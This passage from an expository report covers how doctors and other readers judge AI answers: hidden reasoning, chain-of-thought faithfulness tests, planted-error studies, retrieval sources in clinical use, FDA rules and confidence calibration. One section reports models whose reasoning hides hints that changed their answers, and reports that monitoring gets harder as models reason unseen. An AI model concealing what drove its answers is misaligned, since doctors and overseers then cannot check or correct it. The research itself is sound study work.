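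| Company | Can a developer get the raw reasoning? | Can a developer get a summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes, but recent models omit it by default |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, on request |
| Google | No | Yes, on request |
| DeepSeek | Yes | The full text makes one unnecessary |

A physician who uses a hospital's own chat assistant sees only the reasoning its builder chose to show, which may be none. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), ChatGPT shows a summary of the reasoning after a separate model has reviewed the summary and blocked any harmful content.

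The hidden part of a response can be much longer than the visible part. OpenAI's models write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning per response. In a sample response in the older guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens are reasoning, so the user would see about a seventh of what the model wrote.

A summary may not make up for the missing reasoning. OpenAI's sample summary for a question about the capital of France includes a remark that Paris is well known, an idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, and a decision to answer directly. It sounds like a person thinking aloud, but it contains nothing that would help a reader check the answer.

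### Why companies withhold it

Companies give several reasons for hiding a model's raw reasoning, and few of them concern the user's ability to judge an answer. Anthropic cites the prevention of misuse. It also recommends omitting even the summary of the reasoning when an application doesn't display it, so that the answer starts to appear sooner. OpenAI warns developers who run gpt-oss, a family of models it released for others to run themselves, that raw reasoning may contain harmful content or reveal a developer's private instructions. These models provide their raw reasoning, but OpenAI asks developers not to show it to end users.

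When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it hid the model's reasoning from users, partly citing competitive advantage. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* takes this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their own models on the reasoning. OpenAI also wanted to keep the option of monitoring the reasoning, and did not want to show users unfiltered text.

In a hospital, concern about harmful content is a weak reason to hide a model's reasoning, because a physician can probably cope with a tactless sentence. But the commercial reason is as strong there as anywhere else, because any customer who can read the reasoning could also copy it.

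### Slipping a hint into the question

Access to a model's full written reasoning would solve only part of the problem, because that reasoning may not reflect what led to the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it does. They can't observe faithfulness directly, so they change something in the question and check whether the change appears in the reasoning.

Suppose a model reads a case of chest pain and chooses pulmonary embolism from four possible diagnoses. Researchers then add a line to the case saying that a senior colleague suspects pericarditis. If the model now chooses pericarditis, the added line has probably changed its answer. Its written reasoning is unfaithful if it cites only the pain and the heart tracing and leaves out the colleague's opinion, even if the cardiology is sound.

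The answer might also have changed by chance, since models often answer the same question differently on a second run. Suppose the researchers add hints to 100 questions, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 30. When they repeat the original questions without hints, the model switches to that same answer on 3. The hints then account for about 27 of the 30 switches. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 9 of those 27 cases, it was faithful a third of the time.

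Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that included it, so readers can't treat length as a sign that nothing important is missing.

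The test may make models look worse than they are on demanding work. A hint that names an answer takes no working out, so the model can use it without writing anything about it. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the test with hints that were hard to decode. It reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that when the model used these hints, its written reasoning nearly always revealed it. So written reasoning seems to record long, difficult work better than it records everything that influenced an answer.

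But this depends on models having to write difficult work down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, says that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Better models will therefore probably leave more of their work unwritten, even if nobody intends it. The institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

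Doctors often give a model hints, such as by naming the suspected diagnosis in a question or including a referral letter that gives a colleague's opinion. A patient's background can also act as a hint. In Omar and colleagues' test, GPT-5's emergency decisions varied with social and demographic labels, and reasoning that cited only the symptoms would hide that influence.

The exam questions don't show how often this happens in clinical work. A hospital could find out by running its own test cases with and without a colleague's opinion. It could see whether the answer changed without access to the raw reasoning, but it would need that access to check whether the model mentioned the reason for the change.

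### Planted errors and who noticed them

Even faithful reasoning is useful only if its readers notice what is wrong with it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting errors in reasoning about everyday moral questions. Each question paired a picture with a short description, and the model judged the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers chose moral questions because readers can't easily look up the right answer, so they have to judge the reasoning itself.

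An OpenAI model, GPT-4V, wrote clear step-by-step reasoning for 400 scenes. GPT-5.2 and two human annotators checked it for errors. Park and colleagues left some of these texts clean and planted one of three kinds of error in the others:

- an omission, which skips a critical premise or step;
- a contradiction, which conflicts with an earlier step or the conclusion;
- a hallucination, which adds a detail found in neither the picture nor the description.

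Eight hundred people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each read one text. They first answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they would be to trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
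| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants caught about two thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but missed most of the omissions. The first row shows how often they reported an error when there was none. Suppose half of all texts contain an omission. If a reader as accurate as these participants finds nothing wrong with a text, there is still a 42 percent chance that it contains an omission. For contradictions, under the same assumption, the chance is 27 percent.

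Omissions were also the most common error in reasoning that six models wrote without tampering. GPT-5.2 classified these errors, and human reviewers agreed with it on 92 percent of a sample. Models may well omit things more often than this suggests, since GPT-5.2 had trouble spotting omissions too.

Omissions in medical reasoning can be dangerous. One model in Xu and colleagues' study suggested a large fluid infusion for a patient whose heart could not have handled it. The reasoning for such a plan could be correct in everything it said about the kidneys and never mention the heart, so a reader would have to know that the heart mattered to notice the omission.

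Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the omissions readers miss may be harmless. People often leave obvious steps out of arguments, and a reader who fills the gap without noticing loses nothing if the missing step is true, but doing so is dangerous if the step is false.

### Agreement and missed errors

People who missed a planted error responded almost as if the reasoning had contained no errors. Their agreement with the verdict averaged 4.08 and their trust 3.12, compared with 3.30 and 1.99 among those who reported the error.

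Park and colleagues also counted how often someone missed an error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. This happened in 27.5 percent of omission trials, 14.5 percent of contradiction trials and 13.0 percent of hallucination trials. The rate was about twice as high for omissions only because people missed them more often. Among people who missed the error, 45 percent gave a high rating for omissions, 47 percent for contradictions and 39 percent for hallucinations.

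Across all the texts, people who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29), as did people with more trust (−0.45). Readers may stop checking once they like the verdict, as the paper's abstract suggests, but careful readers would also produce a negative correlation, since finding a flaw in an argument is a good reason to agree with it less. Participants also answered the question about errors first, so reporting one may have lowered their later ratings. Park and colleagues caution that their results don't show that agreement reduces attention. An experiment could separate these explanations by recording each reader's own verdict before showing the model's.

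Confident phrases such as "without doubt" made people less likely to report errors than hedges such as "perhaps" did.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The percentages seem to include the clean texts, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for omissions, which readers already found hardest to catch. Tone hardly affected agreement or trust, so asking users how much they trust a model would not have revealed the problem.

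These participants were not experts, and moral questions are very different from medical ones. A cardiologist reading about chest pain has a mental list of conditions to rule out, and would probably notice more omissions. But the study also asked participants directly whether there was an error. A doctor at the end of a long shift gets no such prompt, and so may check less carefully than the participants did.

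### A second model as a checker

Models had the same weakness when Park and colleagues gave them the task. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions but only 30 to 68 percent of the omissions.

Repeating the check helped little. The researchers ran it five times on each of 50 texts per condition. It caught every contradiction in every run, but 58 percent of the omissions were missed in all five. A lawyer who asked a model five times whether a memo was sound could get five reassuring answers even if the memo was missing a step.

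The wording of the request made more difference.

| Request to the checking model | Omissions found | Clean texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of the kinds of error to look for | 79% | 20% |
| Question aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% |

If half the texts had omissions, 80 percent of the alarms raised with the list would be real, compared with 64 percent for the question aimed at omissions. The list is clearly better than the general question, since it finds far more omissions without adding false alarms. Whether to accept the extra false alarms from the question aimed at omissions depends on how much harm a missed step would do. A doctor might accept them before an irreversible operation, but not for every routine prescription.

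### Easier to follow, or easier to judge

Raw reasoning is also often too long to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model that wrote an average of more than 15,000 tokens for mathematical questions, which is roughly 11,000 words, or about 45 minutes of reading.

The program ReTrace uses a second model to divide a model's written reasoning into phases, such as restating the problem or checking a result, and summarise each one. The user sees the phases as nested boxes or on a timeline and can open any of them to read the original words. In an experiment with 18 people, participants understood the model's strategy better with either layout than with the raw text, and felt they needed less effort to do so.

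Felder and colleagues point out that ReTrace makes no claim about how accurately the text reflects the model's underlying process. A reader can also understand the strategy perfectly and still accept a mistake in it, and a summary that drops a step may hide the gap.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, came closer to testing judgement. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual research and logic problems in six formats, and kept 27 that it answered correctly in all six. They planted errors in some of the texts and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find them.

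| Format | Chosen as favourite | Correct texts wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

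The plan was the most popular format, but participants located far fewer errors in it than in plain steps. A plan may make reasoning look orderly without making its individual steps easier to check. Participants also gave plain steps the highest average ratings for ease of understanding and for how much they would rely on the reasoning.

Lim and colleagues have only thin evidence that the popular formats also caused more false alarms, a point they stress. Each participant judged each format on only one problem, and only some of those texts contained errors. The false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent would correspond to two false alarms in 26 texts and five in 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between 95.5 and 57.1 percent in locating errors is much harder to explain by chance.

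Participants' intuitions were also better than the paper suggests. More of them picked the series of smaller problems than any other format as the best for pinpointing errors, and that format came second in the test. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the researchers planted errors in the factual research problems for only two of the formats.

Text length may explain the apparent conflict between the two studies. ReTrace organised long texts that people struggled to read at all, while Lim and colleagues' texts averaged fewer than four steps, so there was little to organise. Structure may help with a text of 11,000 words but get in the way with one of 100. Neither experiment shows whether structure helps people find errors in long reasoning, which a physician would need to know.

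Conklin and North cite a study in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive. They are now comparing their own workspace with ordinary chat and with chat that shows raw reasoning. They plan to count how often people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, which is a better test than whether people like the display.

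### Checking an argument on its merits

One could object that faithfulness matters less than this implies. A mathematician checks a proof line by line and doesn't care how its author came up with it. Lawyers can similarly test a court's stated reasons without knowing what privately moved the judge. An expert could check a model's argument in the same way, whatever produced it. Lim and colleagues take this approach in their experiment, treating reasoning as something for people to inspect and not as a record of the model's computation.

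This works well when a reader can check every step and the steps leave only one possible conclusion. In Landon and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept a patient in hospital after misapplying the definition of acute kidney injury. A doctor who knew the definition could see that the patient's creatinine had risen too little to meet it, and could reject the argument whether or not the definition had really influenced the model.

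The doctor would not need the raw reasoning either, because the explanation in the answer contains everything needed for the check. For questions like this, experts lose little when companies withhold raw reasoning.

Checking an argument on its merits is less effective at catching omissions. An expert can check every written step and still miss an unstated premise. To catch it, the expert has to work out independently what a complete argument would contain, which may take nearly as long as answering the question unaided.

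It also fails when the evidence allows more than one conclusion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert found sound legal analysis in answers that favoured opposite sides, so soundness couldn't show which side to choose. In such cases, it matters why the model chose one conclusion over another. A lawyer would want to know if the model had favoured one party because the question hinted that this party was the client, and a sound argument doesn't reveal that.

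Faithfulness also matters when a user wants to predict how the model will handle the next case. Suppose a model mentions kidney function in its reasoning and then recommends a dose. A doctor may conclude that the model will recommend a lower dose for a patient with weak kidneys. That follows only if kidney function affected the first recommendation. If it didn't, the first answer may still have been right, but the doctor is mistaken about how the model reached it.

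A doctor who uses a model for a second opinion also needs to know whether the opinion is independent. Suppose again that a doctor and a model are each right 80 percent of the time and only two diagnoses are possible. The doctor names a suspected diagnosis in the question. The model repeats it in half of all cases and reaches a conclusion independently in the other half. The table shows how often the diagnosis is right when the two agree and the reasoning contains no sign that the model repeated the doctor's suggestion.

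| How often the reasoning reveals that the model repeated the suspicion | Shared diagnosis is right |
|---|---|
| Always | 94% |
| A quarter of the time | 87% |
| Never | 86% |

A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis may influence the model's answer without the written reasoning revealing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning revealed the influence of hints about a quarter of the time, which is hardly better than never. Reading the reasoning more carefully wouldn't help, because the medical argument could be sound in every case. The doctor can avoid the problem more easily by leaving the suspected diagnosis out of the question.

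## Physicians reading an answer with its sources

A doctor who reads a model's reasoning has only the model's own text to judge by. A cited source offers an outside check, because a passage from a guideline can contradict the answer that cites it. Products that cite sources usually use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question. The model receives those passages with the question, writes its answer from them and lists the ones it used.

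In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use the sources given with a model's answer. The physicians became more accurate overall, but some switched from a right answer to a wrong one after judging that a source supported it.

### Forty-six physicians and an assistant called CORA

Chanda and colleagues built an assistant called CORA for questions about skin disease. For this experiment, it searched 72 European clinical guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. One model checked whether the search had found enough to answer the question. If it hadn't, the model rewrote the query and searched again, for up to three rounds. A second model, Llama-4 Scout, then received the ten most relevant passages, chose one of the multiple-choice answers and listed the passages it had used.

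The 46 physicians came from 21 countries. All but three had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since then. Each worked through 16 questions drawn from existing collections of medical exam questions, which gave 736 decisions in all. Every question had three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and its sources, and rated each source as supporting that answer or not.
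3. The physician kept the first answer or changed it.

The researchers asked the physicians to rate the sources regardless of whether they believed CORA's answer, and repeated this instruction above every rating. They highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage. They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so the physicians had to judge the text rather than its publisher's reputation.

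Accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse.

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

The physicians corrected nearly five answers for every correct one they changed to a wrong one. However, the paper's counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 87.5 percent of the decisions, so a physician who copied it every time without reading the sources would have done better than the average participant. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also did worse than they would have by accepting every answer.

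### Two measures of reliance

Average accuracy combines the answers physicians corrected with the ones they made wrong, so a rise in it doesn't show how well they separated good advice from bad. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures from earlier research on appropriate reliance. Each counts only decisions in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

The first, relative AI reliance, covers the physicians who started out wrong and received correct advice. It is the share who adopted that advice:

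110 / 171 = 64.3%

The second, relative self-reliance, covers the physicians who started out right and received wrong advice. It is the share who kept their own answer:

31 / 48 = 64.6%

A perfect judge of advice would score 100 percent on both measures. Someone who copied every answer from CORA would score 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignored CORA would score the reverse. The physicians fell between these extremes. They rejected about a third of the advice that would have corrected them and followed about a third of the advice that would have misled them.

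The measures leave out 473 decisions in which the physician and CORA were both right and 44 in which both were wrong. No physician ended up with the right answer in those 44, so reading the sources never led a physician to a correct answer that CORA had missed. This limits the value of sources as a safeguard, since a doctor might hope that reading the guideline would reveal what the model had overlooked.

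The second measure also accounts for only 17 of the 23 spoiled answers, so the other six physicians abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given. Wrong advice can't explain those six changes, but slips or second thoughts may.

### When a source seemed to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues then split both measures according to whether the physician had rated at least one source as supporting CORA's answer.

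| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: resisted the advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians resisted nearly all the wrong advice when they saw no support, but they also rejected two thirds of the correct advice. When they saw support, they adopted most of the correct advice but gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

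Physicians who decided that a source supported CORA's answer were only somewhat more likely to reject bad advice than good advice. They dropped their own answer 77 percent of the time when CORA was right and 65 percent of the time when it was wrong.

Going by the counts in the paper, physicians saw support in the sources for half of CORA's wrong answers (46 of 92), compared with about 81 percent of its right ones. Perceived support is therefore a useful signal, but a doctor who accepted every answer that a source seemed to support would accept half of the wrong ones.

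Chanda and colleagues think the trouble comes from passages that are on the right subject but don't establish the answer. Suppose a model recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for a pregnant woman with rosacea, a disease that reddens the face, and cites a guideline passage that recommends doxycycline for rosacea. The passage would seem to support the answer, although doctors generally avoid this antibiotic in pregnancy. A doctor who checked only that the citation was real and the passage accurate would find nothing wrong. The doctor has to notice that the passage doesn't address pregnancy, just as a reader of a model's written reasoning has to notice what it omits.

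The physicians generally did better by changing their minds, correcting about six answers for every one they spoiled. Of the 144 disagreements in which they saw support for CORA's answer and one side was right, CORA was right in 121, or 84 percent. Even when they saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 disagreements, so by resisting they lost more right answers than they saved. A physician with no other information would have done best to defer every time.

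That policy depends on CORA being more accurate than the physician. On a subject where the model was less accurate than its user, trusting apparent support would do more harm than good, and the user would get no warning of this.

### Small groups and ratings that nobody randomised

The most striking figures come from 23 decisions with perceived support and 25 without. The 95 percent confidence intervals for resisting wrong advice are 17 to 53 percent in the first group and 79 to 100 percent in the second. They don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be much smaller than 57 points. Several physicians also answered many of the same questions, so a single misleading passage could account for more than one of the 23 decisions.

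A larger problem is that the researchers didn't assign support at random. The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, after seeing the answer. A physician who was unsure of their own choice, or whom CORA had already persuaded, may have been readier both to see support in a passage and to switch. That doubt or persuasion would then have caused both the rating and the switch, and the passage might have had little effect. Chanda and colleagues accept this and say that their results show a link between perceived support and deference. To test whether one causes the other, they propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that truly support them, merely match the topic, or contradict them, and with no passages at all.

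The experiment also lacked a group that saw CORA's answer without sources and a group that answered each question twice without CORA. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from seeing the answer alone or from reconsidering the question. CORA's advice must have mattered a good deal, since all 110 corrected answers were on questions CORA got right, but how much the sources added is unknown.

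Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout because a hospital can run it on its own computers, which protects patient data, and can keep the version fixed. On the 2,207 questions from which they drew their sample, it was right about 87 percent of the time with retrieval, compared with 93 percent for GPT-5. A stronger model would give physicians fewer wrong answers to resist, but its remaining errors might look better supported if it is also better at finding passages that seem to fit.

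Retrieval helped the weaker models most. On the exam questions, it raised Gemma 3's accuracy from 76.9 to 85.5 percent and GPT-5's by 0.3 points. The gains were larger, at 22.7 points for Gemma 3 and 3.4 for GPT-5, on questions based on case reports published in 2025 or later, which the models could not have seen in training. A doctor using a strong model may therefore get little extra accuracy from retrieval on textbook questions, and would want the sources mainly to check the answer.

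The experiment's conditions were favourable in that it used only questions for which the search had found enough material, just 45 percent of the original collection. On the rest, a doctor would presumably see looser matches more often. The answer key may also be wrong or out of date for a few questions, in which case a current guideline could support an answer that was counted as an error.

Other features of the design could have shifted the results in either direction. The rating step made physicians look at every source, which a doctor on a busy ward might not do. But the researchers also removed the titles, and a passage might have been more persuasive under the name of a well-known guideline. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's stated trust in a model's answers.

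### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did vary sources at random, and they reached a more encouraging conclusion about them. They began by watching 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. Three features of the responses seemed to affect whether people relied on them: explanations, contradictions within or between responses, and sources.

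For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 308 adults in the United States online. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers took the questions from children's books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.

For each question, participants saw one prepared answer from an invented model called Theta. The answer was right or wrong, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once, on randomly chosen questions. Participants could open the links but did not have to, and Kim and colleagues asked them not to search the internet on their own.

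| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, participants agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers mostly chose questions on which the wrong answer sounds more plausible.

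Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, even when it was wrong. Agreement rose by 11.0 percentage points for right answers and by 4.6 points for wrong ones. In the statistical model, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8, and Kim and colleagues found that this effect did not differ significantly for wrong answers.

Sources, in contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the 6.2-point rise alone was not. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sources reduce over-reliance than that they help people accept good advice. Participants who saw sources without an explanation still accepted 68 percent of the wrong answers. Adding an explanation raised that figure to 77 percent, almost as high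 as for participants who saw neither.

Which display is best depends on how often the model is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants answered 52.6 percent of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5 percent with both sources and an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 percent of the time, they would score 69 percent with sources alone and 74 percent with both. The two displays would produce equal accuracy if the model were right about 57 percent of the time. Most products for doctors are probably right much more often than that, so leaving out the explanation would lower their users' average accuracy, even though it would help them catch more of the model's errors.

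Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and participants opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases that offered them. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't. Part of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely both to open a link and to get the question right. Even among those who opened a link, nearly two thirds still gave the wrong answer. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes against 1.1), a difference a busy doctor would notice.

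Contradictions had a clearer effect on whether participants agreed with wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta, for example, answered yes to the question about Brazil but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent and about 73 percent when there was none.

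Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect such contradictions and highlight them. That seems worth trying, because seven in ten participants accepted an answer whose own explanation disproved it. Readers in Park and colleagues' study caught most contradictions when asked directly about errors, and a highlight might prompt people similarly.

The evidence on contradictions is weaker than the evidence on explanations and sources. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so participants may have found those three wrong answers less believable for other reasons. The contradictions were also easy to spot in a short paragraph. A doctor would have more trouble noticing that two drug doses contradict each other when they are several paragraphs apart in a long answer. Highlighting contradictions also would not flag wrong answers with consistent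 explanations, which misled people most.

### How both studies can be right

Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced over-reliance, while Chanda and colleagues found that physicians gave in to wrong advice when a source seemed to support it. The two studies made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared answers that had sources with answers that had none. All of CORA's answers had sources, and Chanda and colleagues compared cases in which physicians saw support with cases in which they didn't. The physicians resisted 64.6 percent of the wrong advice overall. CORA's sources reduced over-reliance if the physicians would have resisted less than that without sources, and increased it if they would have resisted more. The experiment can't show which happened, because no physician saw an answer without sources.

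The sources also related to the answers differently. Kim and colleagues deliberately wrote some wrong answers for Theta, then attached links to real, relevant and mostly accurate sources. Anyone who read the page about Brazil's population would find figures that contradicted Theta's answer. Llama-4 Scout generated its answers from the passages it cited, so its errors often came from misinterpreting a passage close to the subject or drawing more from it than it supported. A reader who checks such a passage is much less likely to notice the error.

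We can roughly estimate how much this could matter by assuming that perceived support causes physicians to give in at the rates Chanda and colleagues observed.

| Share of wrong answers whose sources seem to support them | Share of wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 81% |
| 48% (as in the experiment) | 65% |
| 80% | 46% |

The same physicians, reading in the same way, would look well protected with one set of sources and badly exposed with another. Kim and colleagues, who tested only good sources, had warned that poor ones might do harm by making a response look more trustworthy.

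The participants also differed. Most people can only guess at the answers to Kim and colleagues' questions, while the physicians already had their own answers, which were right 71 percent of the time. Expertise should make it easier to see that a passage doesn't address the question. It evidently did in the 25 cases where the physicians saw no support, but it didn't stop them from giving up a right answer in 15 cases. Neither study compared experts with laypeople on the same questions, so how much expertise helps remains unknown.

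Both results support giving readers sources they can check against the exact claim. A link to a forty-page guideline is hard to use. A passage that names the right drug is only weak evidence that the claim is correct. Chanda and colleagues suggest that products should warn users when the search found little, indicate whether a passage establishes the answer or only matches its subject, and require a deliberate check before a physician changes an answer. They have not yet tested these proposals. The second would need another model to judge the passages, and that model could make the same mistake as the physicians.

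### A legal exemption that assumes physicians can check

US law relies on this kind of checking. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that supports diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support or offer recommendations to health professionals, not patients. Its purpose must also include enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

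FDA's current interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It isn't legally binding. It recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, identifying the sources behind a recommendation, and pointing out when patient information is missing. *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says some generative AI features can qualify if clinicians can understand and verify the logic and data behind them.

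Software that gives a single recommendation, as CORA did, doesn't strictly meet the third condition. But the FDA says it won't enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. That policy doesn't seem to cover close decisions such as Landon and colleagues' transfusion question.

The guidance recognises automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It treats urgency as the main danger because a doctor in a hurry has no time to consider other information, so it does not exempt software for time-critical decisions from regulation. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) told developers that a program that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician remains a regulated device. The only research the guidance cites on automation bias is a conference paper from 2004.

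CORA is a useful test of the assumption behind the exemption because it showed physicians passages from guidelines and a textbook, none of the decisions was urgent, and the physicians had the last word. The results partly support the assumption, since the physicians became more accurate and rejected nearly all the wrong advice when they saw that the sources didn't back it. But they also reviewed the basis of CORA's advice in the 23 cases where the sources seemed to support wrong advice, and in 15 of those they discarded a right answer. Time pressure is unlikely to be the whole reason, although the researchers' estimate of 20 to 30 minutes for the session allowed less than two minutes for each question.

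The comparison is limited because CORA is a research tool, its users were answering exam questions, and the physicians did not receive the account of testing and known weaknesses that the guidance recommends. That account might have made them more careful, but it might also have made them defer more if they had learned that CORA was right more often than they were.

It is also somewhat unclear what "the basis" of a language model's recommendation is. The guidance is written for software that matches a patient's details to the criteria in a guideline, where a clinician can follow each step. A language model that cites a guideline may have reached its answer in some other way. The clinician can review whether the cited passage justifies the answer, but can't check whether the model used it to reach that answer.

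The rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA requested comments on AI that generates text or images. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers how to assess risk, test products before sale and monitor them afterwards, but states that it proposes no change in policy. Groups representing healthcare providers responded that developers should answer for the safety and performance of such devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). This response suggests that the people who would review a device's recommendations doubt how much they can judge, though it doesn't contradict the exemption outright, since evaluating a product is a bigger job than reviewing one recommendation.

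Under the current guidance, some developers may need usability tests to show that their software meets the fourth condition. A demanding test would follow the experiment that Chanda and colleagues propose. The developer would give clinicians some wrong recommendations, each with a genuine passage on the right disease and drug, and count how many the clinicians reject.

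## Stating the model's confidence in words and numbers

A doctor or lawyer who can't check every source would gain most from knowing which answers to check. They could use the model's stated confidence to decide, if it separates right answers from wrong ones and they interpret it correctly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, but its models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) date from 2022 to 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

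### Measuring the model's confidence and the reader's

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions. To measure each model's confidence, the researchers took the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a model gave A a probability of 0.40, B 0.20, and C and D 0.10 each, the rescaled figures would be 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The model's answer would be A, with a confidence of 50 percent.

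GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in its own words, so there were no answer letters to compare. The researchers showed the model each question again with its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They measured its confidence as the probability of "true", rescaled against "false".

The readers were Americans recruited online, and most had no expert knowledge of the subjects. Each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence figure, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

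Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 63 percent of the trivia questions they chose, compared with 85 percent of the larger set the questions came from. Readers who expected the model to do as well as usual would therefore have overestimated its accuracy from the start.

### Expected calibration error

The researchers scored both sets of estimates for calibration and discrimination. Their measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence. Within each band it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring which is larger. It then averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers:

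ECE = Σ (n / N) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here n is the number of answers in a band and N is the total. An invented set of 100 answers shows how it works.

| Average confidence in the band | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution |
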